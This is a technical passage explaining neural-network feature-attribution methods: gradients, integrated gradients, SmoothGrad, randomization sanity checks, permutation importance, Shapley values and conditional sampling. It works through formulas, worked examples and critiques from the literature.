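The most common nonlinear function in modern networks is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. A network with one input $x$ can use it to compute $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets a saliency score of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. An S-shaped curve has nearly the same problem. For example, $1/(1+e^{5-10x})$ rises from about 0 to about 1 over the same range, but its slope at $x = 2$ is only 0.000003.

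The derivative for an input can be close to zero even when the input matters to the output. This problem, known as *saturation*, is likely to arise where a network is most certain. If an applicant earns five times what the bank requires, another hundred euros barely changes the output, so the derivative for income is close to zero. The derivative correctly describes the effect of the extra hundred euros, but it doesn't explain why the application succeeded.

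One early modification multiplies the derivative by the value of the input. *Gradient times input* is

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and its purpose is to turn slopes into contributions. In a linear model, $w_i x_i$ is exactly what input $i$ adds to the output. For a nonlinear network, Koenen and Wright derive the formula by extending the tangent at $x$ back to an input of all zeros and ignoring the error of this approximation, along with the output at zero. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that in a ReLU network without biases the products add up to the output exactly. With biases, some of the output belongs to the biases, and in the example at $x = 2$ all of it does.

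Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the product of gradient and input can address saturation. It can't do so here, since $2 \times 0$ is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also point out in *SmoothGrad* that if zero stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognizes the ball.

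### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *integrated gradients* to solve the saturation problem. The user first chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the derivative along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

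In the saturated example, take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole difference between $f(2) = 1$ and $f(0) = 0$. This holds in general and is called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness also provides a check on the sum used to approximate the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000. The method therefore takes far more computation than a single gradient, but the amount still doesn't grow directly with the number of inputs.

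Integrated gradients gives the same scores after a change of units, provided that the user converts the baseline too. Gradient times input gives the same score if we switch from metres to centimetres, but not if we switch from Celsius to kelvin, which moves the zero point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses invariance to such changes as one of a set of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Its proofs were needed because other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness.

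The choice of baseline remains a serious difficulty because it can change the score. In the saturated example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 reduces the score from 1 to 0, because the function is flat from 1 to 2. Both scores are correct, since each measures how much the output differs from its value at the baseline, $f(0)$ or $f(1)$. An applicant would likewise get different explanations when compared with someone who has no income and with the average customer.

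Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. They suggest black for images but note that an image of pure noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the black ball disappears again. The absence of signal is hard to define for a table of medical data, where a blood pressure of zero, for example, is not neutral. *Expected gradients*, a variant that Koenen and Wright describe, draws many baselines from the data and averages the results. This avoids having to justify a single baseline, but the score then depends on the population from which the baselines come.

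The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. The points along it are mixtures of the two, and some may be *off-distribution inputs*, unlike anything the network saw in training. Other paths also satisfy completeness, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) is one attempt to replace the straight line.

Even with a fixed baseline, integrated gradients can rank inputs in an order that conflicts with the network's response at the point in question. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

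| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, yet integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$ at one point and below it at another. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because a linear function of $p$ inputs has $p$ weights and a constant, while a saliency map has only $p$ numbers. No map can therefore always account for the full output and also stay the same wherever the network follows the same linear function.

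The table gives little reason to prefer either method, although the paper calls the behaviour of integrated gradients counter-intuitive. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in an input, while integrated gradients adds up the effects of changes along the path from the baseline. An auditor who wants to know what a small rise in income would do should use the gradient. Integrated gradients is better for explaining how a score came to be so far above that of a reference case.

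### Noise, SmoothGrad and its variants

Gradient maps of images usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suggested a reason. They followed the derivatives for one pixel while changing an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network's classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply. If the slope at one point is that unstable, its average over the neighbourhood may be more informative. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

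$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative with respect to input $i$. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of the input values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye, so their results show that SmoothGrad makes maps more legible. They do not show that the scattered pixels were irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues themselves allow that such pixels could be central to how the network decides.

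Adding noise has side effects. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies fall outside the valid range of pixel values, and estimates that this can account for as much as 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, go further and argue that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expand it into a series, which for a single input begins

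$$f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \dots$$

and find higher derivatives where they expected a smoothing term. Their expansion is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. This is simply the series one gets by averaging a function over normally distributed noise, which is a standard way of smoothing it.

Two variants combine the noisy gradients differently. *SmoothGrad-Squared* squares them before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. *VarGrad*, from the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), takes their variance:

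$$\mathrm{SG^2}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_i(x+\varepsilon_k)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_i = \mathrm{SG^2}_i - (\mathrm{SG}_i)^2$$

The definition of SmoothGrad-Squared here comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), who found both variants far better than plain SmoothGrad in tests with retraining. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same name for the square of the averaged gradient, which can be very different. If a slope is $+1$ for half of the noisy copies and $-1$ for the other half, the first definition, the average of the squared gradients, gives 1 and the second gives 0.

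VarGrad is an odd measure of relevance. Seo and colleagues show that it doesn't depend on the gradient at the input, only on higher derivatives. An input that the network uses in a purely linear way therefore scores zero, however large its effect. The following table compares the methods on the saturated function and on a linear one, with a baseline of 0 and noise of $\sigma = 0.2$:

| Method | $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$ | $5x$ at $x=2$ |
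|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 10 |
| SmoothGrad | below 0.000001 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | below 0.000001 | 25 |
| VarGrad | below 0.000001 | 0 |

Noise of this size almost never moves the input from 2 to below 1, where the function slopes, so none of the three noise-based methods solves the saturation problem.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) changed the network instead, in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. During training, they repeatedly masked the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalized the network if its output changed. This concentrated the gradients on fewer inputs without reducing accuracy, but training an image classifier took about three times as long. The method has to be applied during training, so it can't be used to audit an existing network.

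### The randomization tests

By 2018 there were many gradient methods, and people mostly judged them by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more objective minimum requirement, that a map which explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or in a single layer while the others kept their trained weights. They applied this to Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In their second test, they trained the smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, without learning anything about the real relation between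 images and labels. In both tests, they compared the new saliency maps with the originals by rank correlation and by measures of visual similarity.

The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of an image. *Guided backpropagation* failed. It discards negative values at each ReLU as it computes the gradient, which produces especially crisp pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

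With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still recognizable in the maps after several blocks of Inception had been randomized, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, so the outlines of the image remain visible even when the gradient is random.

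Sundararajan and Taly had already replied to the earlier workshop paper in *A Note about* (2018). According to the summary in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), they objected that integrated gradients passes the sanity check if one keeps the signs. The objection is sound for this method, since positive and negative contributions mean opposite things. The warning still applies to anyone who looks only at absolute values, which are all that many published maps show.

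Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit just because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar maps prove little. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those from a random network highlighted both. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation showed this difference. The failure of guided backpropagation therefore seems to depend partly on the task, but its insensitivity on ordinary photographs is still a good reason not to rely on it there.

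Binder and colleagues made the more fundamental criticism that the randomization tests favor noise. Two maps of independent random numbers have almost no similarity, so a method that outputs random numbers gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score well. Binder and colleagues then covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the network's output fell. Here guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization tests. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred patches can also produce off-distribution inputs, so the result shows that the order depends on the test, but not which order is right.

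Binder and colleagues also showed that a good saliency map should sometimes stay much the same when weights are randomized. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a completely different map would have been misleading. They concluded that randomization tests can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

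Researchers still use the tests mainly in this way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) both randomize weights to check that their maps depend on what the network has learned. The results still depend on the details of the procedure. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the correlation with the original map was at most 0.28 when layers were randomized cumulatively from the top, but 0.92 when only the fourth layer was randomized.

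*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. To see why they are not sufficient, suppose a method computes the plain gradient and then moves every score to a different pixel, using the same rearrangement each time. The rank correlation between any two maps is unchanged, so by that measure the new method passes whenever the gradient does, even though every score is on the wrong pixel.

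## Perturbation saliency: changing an input while the network stays fixed

Saturation can make the gradient a poor measure of an input's effect, and a natural remedy is to change the input by a larger amount. Perturbation saliency replaces an input with a different value, runs the same network again and measures how much the output changes.

The result is easy to interpret. For example, a loan applicant's credit score would have been 40 points lower with an average income. The method also needs no access to the weights, so an auditor who isn't allowed to see inside the bank's network can still submit altered applications. In *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) points out that perturbation works with any prediction model, including decision trees, which have no useful derivatives. If the correct answers are known, the auditor can also record the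 change in the network's error, which is at least in the same units as the result of full retraining.

### Relevance as a rise in error

Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure is an early example. It defines an input's relevance as the rise in error when that input's gate closes. Scoring $p$ inputs exactly on $n$ examples takes $n(p+1)$ network evaluations, including one per example with every gate open. Their approximation uses the slope of the error with respect to the gate, measured at the open position, and needs only one forward and one backward pass per example.

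This slope is closely related to gradient times input. The network receives $\alpha_i x_i$ in place of $x_i$, so the output changes with the gate at the rate $x_i\,\partial\hat{y}/\partial x_i$. For the mean squared error, the approximate relevance is therefore

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}} (y-\hat{y})\;x_i\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i}$$

In a well-trained network the factor $(y-\hat{y})$ is close to zero, so all the scores shrink, and the few examples with the largest remaining errors dominate them. Mozer and Smolensky saw this in a network trained to turn its output on if A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. One hidden unit had learned the A-and-B rule, which accounts for fifteen of the sixteen cases, and another had learned the all-off exception. With squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher than the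 rule unit, at 0.033 against 0.029. They switched to absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the fit improves, and the scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

Even then, the slope can be far from the actual rise in error. In their test with four inputs, of which only A was needed, removing A raised the error by 5.36, but the approximation gave 0.46. The slope at the open gate was probably small because the units were near saturation. The approximation still ranked A far ahead of the other inputs, and pruning depends only on the order. In another test, seven features described toy trains, and either of two pairs of features was enough to classify them. Repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring input and retraining left one of these pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would do so in 9.5% of runs.

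### Mean substitution and occlusion

Closing the gate sets an input to zero, which may be an absurd value. If a network takes blood pressure in its usual units, a zero shifts the incoming activity of every hidden unit far from anything that occurred in training. Utans, Moody and colleagues, in *Variable Selection for Neural Networks*, therefore use the average $\bar{x}_i$, because training has adjusted the biases of the hidden units to inputs around that value. The score under mean substitution is

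$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}}\Big[\big(y - f(x_1,\dots,\bar{x}_i,\dots,x_p)\big)^2 - \big(y-f(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

which again takes $n(p+1)$ evaluations.

Utans and colleagues used these scores to forecast the growth of US industrial production twelve months ahead. They had 480 months of data (1950 to 1989) and 48 candidate inputs derived from about ten economic series. They removed the lowest-scoring inputs, leaving 13, which cut the network's weights from 151 to 46. The smaller network predicted the test months better. The scores were therefore good enough to discard useless inputs, but this result is weaker evidence that they ranked the top inputs correctly, because several versions of the same economic series could substitute for one another.

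A single pixel in an image rarely matters, so *occlusion* covers a whole region with a grey or blurred patch and records how far the network's output for the chosen class falls. Moving the patch across the image produces a map of these falls. With $q$ patch positions, this takes $q+1$ evaluations, including one of the original image. A 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 16-by-16-pixel squares needs 197 evaluations, or 730 if the patch moves eight pixels at a time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists several later methods that choose the masks differently, including one that learns which region to blur and one that tries many random masks.

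### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests, models that average many decision trees. Instead of inserting one fixed value, it shuffles the values of input $i$ among the examples, so that each patient receives another patient's blood pressure:

$$\mathrm{PI}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}}\Big[L\big(y, f(x^{\pi,i})\big) - L\big(y,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

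Here $L$ is the error on one example and $x^{\pi,i}$ is the example with the shuffled value. The result depends on the shuffle, so the documentation of the package *xplainfi* (2026) recommends averaging over several shuffles. With $K$ shuffles, the method takes $n(Kp+1)$ evaluations.

Shuffling an input has an advantage over replacing it with its mean when the network is nonlinear. Suppose the earlier function $x_1^2 + x_2$, with independent, normally distributed inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, predicts the target perfectly. Mean substitution gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of 1. Shuffling gives them scores of 4 and 2, a 2:1 ratio that matches their shares of the output's variance. Mean substitution exaggerates the relevance of $x_1$ because the average input does not produce the average output. Setting $x_1$ to zero makes the predictions too low by 1 on average.

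A positive score may also be due to chance in the sample. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) masks an input across the test examples and tests whether the median change in performance is above zero. This test requires few assumptions about the data, but it can miss an input that rarely matters. In the problem with the rule and one exception, changing input C affects the answer only when A, B and D are all off, so the median change in accuracy is zero even though the network needs C to get every case right.

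### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can fail when inputs can stand in for one another. Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor, and this applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so both score zero, although together they are the whole reason for the approval. Robnik-Šikonja describes a solution that considers every subset of the inputs and is equivalent to the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's average output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

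$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of input $i$ is how much the output changes when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one by one. If the starting point is an applicant with neither a high income nor a guarantor, the income and the guarantor each receive a Shapley value of one half.

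Shapley values also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, which one-at-a-time scores generally don't. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a network that determines whether an odd number of its three on-off inputs are on. Hiding any one input reduces the probability of the correct answer from 1 to 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. These scores add up to 1.5, but the prediction is 0.5 above the average. The Shapley values are 1/6 each, which add up to 0.5.

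Calculating this exactly for one prediction takes about $B \cdot 2^p$ evaluations of the network, where $p$ is the number of inputs and $B$ is the number of examples from the data that supply values for the hidden inputs. With 20 inputs there are already more than a million subsets, so in practice software samples them. For the tabular data in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues combined 500 sampled subsets with 100 examples, or about 50,000 evaluations per prediction. They used SHAP, the most popular implementation, which keeps the network fixed and averages over the hidden inputs. Retraining a network for every subset instead would multiply the computation further.

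The payoff can be a measure of performance instead of the output. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) divides such a measure among the inputs to find which ones contribute most to the accuracy of a loan-default model.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these methods run the network on altered inputs, some of which could never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values produces pregnant men. Training did not determine what the network should output for them, so error may rise because these cases are unfamiliar to the network rather than because information about pregnancy was lost.

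Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with data for which they knew the right answer. Ten inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, determined the target:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise}$$

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. All inputs were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 examples. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units to each dataset, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

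Without correlation, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The linear regression kept the correct order, so correlation alone does not distort the ranking if the model extends correctly beyond the data. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch reduced the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the number of examples from 100 to 5,000. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the average rank of the two inputs moved closer to the correct value of 4 but never fell below 5.

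To see what went wrong, they trained models on a target that depended only on $x_1$, with an irrelevant but correlated $x_2$. The models were accurate where there were data. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, the forest's predictions depended on $x_2$, and the neural networks disagreed with one another. If a network's predictions there have random errors with variance $s^2$, shuffling adds about $s^2$ to the score. In the first simulation, the correct scores are 0.167 for $x_1$ and 0.24 for $x_9$, so $x_1$ scores higher than $x_9$ once the typical error at the shuffled points exceeds 0.27. The target has a standard deviation of about 1, so an error of that size is not large.

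However, neural networks don't always extrapolate badly. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the main simulation with different software. Their networks reached a mean squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise. At a correlation of 0.9, the permutation scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose for the random forest but stayed close to their zero-correlation values for the neural network. The target in this simulation is linear, and a network that has learned it almost perfectly can apparently extend it into the empty corners. This is somewhat reassuring for simple problems, but low error on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee good extrapolation, because the test data don't reach the corners either.

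The errors can be very large on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house prices with a regression that included products of pairs of inputs. Shuffling one variable, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. Always guessing the average price would give a squared error of only 84, the variance of the prices, so lost information can't explain a rise of that size. For the same regression, one house worth 8.8 had a SHAP value of 448 for its property-tax rate (all prices and SHAP values are in thousands of dollars), because the calculation included altered versions of the house, one with a predicted price of −1,000. The neural network they trained on these data was less affected.

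### Sampling from the conditional distribution

The standard reply to this objection is to replace an input with a value that is plausible given the other inputs. A man then always receives the value "not pregnant", while a young woman may receive either value. The formula is the same as for permutation importance, except that the new value is drawn from the distribution of $x_i$ given the remaining inputs. Strobl and colleagues proposed this for random forests in 2008.

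This distribution is known only in simulations. Hooker and Mentch point out that estimating it requires building another model for each input. The simplest approach shuffles $x_i$ only among examples with similar values of the other inputs. But with ten other inputs, each divided into three ranges, there are 59,049 groups, and most of 2,000 examples would be alone in their group. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that the groups must be made so wide that the method may still extrapolate substantially.

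Another approach predicts $x_i$ from the other inputs and shuffles only the prediction errors. This can also produce impossible values, so Borgonovo and colleagues first transform each input to a normal distribution, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale and transform back. They prove that the new examples have the same distribution as the old ones if the transformed inputs are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula). *xplainfi* offers several alternatives, including a method based on random forests that can handle a mix of numerical and categorical inputs but takes more computation.

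In the Boston regression, the transformation reduced the score from 220 to 0.72. A second method by Borgonovo and colleagues reduced it only to 54, using "knockoffs", artificial inputs that imitate the dependence among the real ones. A 75-fold difference between two reasonable methods is hard to accept in a measure of relevance. *TRIP* (2025) suggests testing for extrapolation first and using conditional sampling only where ordinary permutation scores are inflated.

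Conditional sampling also changes what the score measures. The table below gives the scores for $x_1$ in a linear model with two inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, using results from Hooker and Mentch and from Gao and colleagues. The last column uses $\beta_1 = \sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

| Method | Rise in squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution | $\beta_1^2\sigma^2$ | 1 |
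| Permutation | $2\beta_1^2\sigma^2$ | 2 |
| Conditional sampling | $2\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$ | 0.38 |
| Full retraining | $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$ | 0.19 |

The factor of 2 arises because a random replacement adds its own variance to the error, while an average does not. This factor does not affect the ranking. Conditional sampling and full retraining share the factor $1-\rho^2$, so in this model they give the same ranking, although conditional sampling leaves the network fixed.

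Researchers still disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whether conditional permutation is an improvement. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional score, 0.033 for $x_1$ in the ten-input simulation, as the ground truth and say extrapolation inflates the higher permutation scores. But their neural network's permutation score of about 0.167 is a correct measure of something different, the effect of changing $x_1$ alone, rather than an extrapolation error, since the target rises by 1 when $x_1$ rises by 1 and everything else stays the same. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues instead that conditional permutation badly underestimates the importance of correlated inputs.

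The bank's auditor has reason to side with the second view, because conditional sampling will give postcode a score near zero if the other inputs predict it well, however heavily the network relies on it. *Accumulated local effects*, the technique in the title of the 2025 paper, is a way to avoid impossible inputs while still measuring the network's reliance on each input. It moves an input only across a narrow interval around its actual value, so the altered example stays close to real ones, and adds up the resulting changes in output over many intervals. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two scores of this kind. One ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, as the auditor would want, but the other ranked the inputs poorly. The values also depend on how finely one divides the range.

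### A limit on the error

Egmont-Petersen and colleagues reliably relate fixed-network scores to full retraining through lower bounds on the accuracy of a classifier rebuilt without an input. *Specification and assessment of methods supporting the development of neural networks* (Egmont-Petersen, 1996) defines the two main ideas behind these bounds. *Replaceability* is the expected loss of performance when an input's conditional mean replaces its value. *Influence* is the probability that changing the input could change the predicted class while the other inputs stay fixed.

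The reason for the bound is simple. Suppose we fill in input $k$ with some value $m(x_{-k})$ calculated from the remaining inputs $x_{-k}$. The network together with this rule,

$$g(x_{-k}) = f\big(x_{-k},\, m(x_{-k})\big)$$

is itself a classifier that doesn't use input $k$. As with partial retraining, the best classifier without that input can only do as well or better. If the network is right in 90% of cases, and in 87% after the substitution, a rebuilt classifier can reach at least 87%, so the loss from doing without the input is at most three percentage points.

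A similar argument works for influence. If input $k$ could change the predicted class in 5% of cases, then in the other 95% the remaining inputs determine the network's answer. A classifier without $k$ can copy those answers, so it loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. Egmont-Petersen's thesis summary calls the measures lower bounds on an input's contribution, but this reasoning supports the wording of the 1998 paper, because a lower bound on the accuracy that remains is an upper bound on the contribution.

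The argument does not require the altered inputs to be realistic. Mean substitution and permutation also replace the input without using its true value, so on average neither can beat the best predictor without that input. With enough test data, a low score from either method is therefore good evidence that a predictor rebuilt without the input could match the present network. A high score is much weaker evidence that it could not, since the rise in error may come from extrapolation or from the network's failure to use another input that could replace this one. The bound applies to one input at a time, so two inputs that can replace each other may both score low even though at least one is necessary. The bound also doesn't apply to changes in the output for a single applicant, because there is no average accuracy to compare.

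### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for inferring how a single prediction would change if an input changed. People often make this kind of inference. In a study of cancer trials, for example, researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

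It applies to every method whose scores are complete and *linear*. Complete scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. Linear here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on that input's function. It also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the case in question, and that the class of possible networks can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

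Now let a user try to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the case, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", from the scores alone. Call the probability of recognizing the first kind the specificity and the probability of recognizing the second kind the sensitivity, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

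and a user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin does just as well.

Two networks with income as their only input show why. The first computes $x/2$. The second computes $2x$ up to an income of 1 and $3-x$ above it. Both output 0 at the baseline income of 0 and 1 for an applicant with an income of 2, so completeness forces a score of 1 in both cases. Yet a higher income would raise the first network's output for this applicant and lower the second's. The proof generalizes this construction to show that for any behaviour near the case and any score, there is a network that has both.

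Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks avoid the worst case, using five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the saliency scores revealed if the change had a substantial effect, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the case) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

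The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, or to linear models, for which all these methods recover the local behaviour. It also doesn't cover permutation importance for a whole dataset. Nor does it show that Shapley values incorrectly divide up the difference between a prediction and the average, only that this division is a poor guide to what happens if an input changes.

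One can measure the effect of a particular change by making it and observing the output. To find the correct answers for their experiment, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of each case with different values of one input and ran the network on them. For ten inputs this takes 200 evaluations, compared with about 50,000 for the SHAP scores, which failed to reveal those answers. Combinations of inputs are harder to test. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect with over 90% probability whether small changes to ten pixels together can affect the output, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

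## Redundant inputs: what a network uses and what it needs

Saliency and retraining results differ most when a network has *redundant inputs*, which carry some or all of the same information about the target. The network can then make the same predictions in several ways. Saliency methods measure how much it *uses* each input in the way it happened to learn, while retraining measures how much it *needs* an input, meaning how much worse its predictions become when that input is missing and the weights can adjust.

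### One network scored by every method

The three-input network from the section on partial retraining is a simple example of the disagreement. It computes $\hat{y} = x_1 + 0.5x_3$, which matches its target exactly. The input $x_2$ has zero weight but a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Ratio of $x_1$ to $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
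| Mean substitution | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Partial retraining | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Shapley values with retraining | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the gradient is a slope and the other scores are amounts of squared error. The gradient, mean substitution and permutation all rank $x_1$ first, while partial retraining ranks $x_3$ first, as full retraining would.

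Mean substitution removes a signal with a variance of 1 and keeps the other weights fixed. Most of that signal is still available in $x_2$, but the network can't use it because the weight of $x_2$ is zero. Partial retraining raises this weight to 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.19. No other input can replace $x_3$, so removing it produces an error of 0.25 with or without retraining.

Gao and colleagues prove a formula for the gap between mean substitution and retraining in linear models. With $\beta_k$ as the coefficient of input $k$ and $R_k^2$ as the share of its variance that the other inputs predict, their result amounts to

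$$\underbrace{\beta_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_k)}_{\text{mean substitution}} = \underbrace{\beta_k^2\,(1-R_k^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_k)}_{\text{retraining}} + \underbrace{\beta_k^2\,R_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_k)}_{\text{replaceable}}$$

For $x_1$ this is $1 = 0.19 + 0.81$. The formula describes the best linear fit, even if the true relationship is not linear. By this formula, $x_3$ overtakes $x_1$ in the example once $1-\rho^2$ falls below 0.25, which means a correlation above about 0.87.

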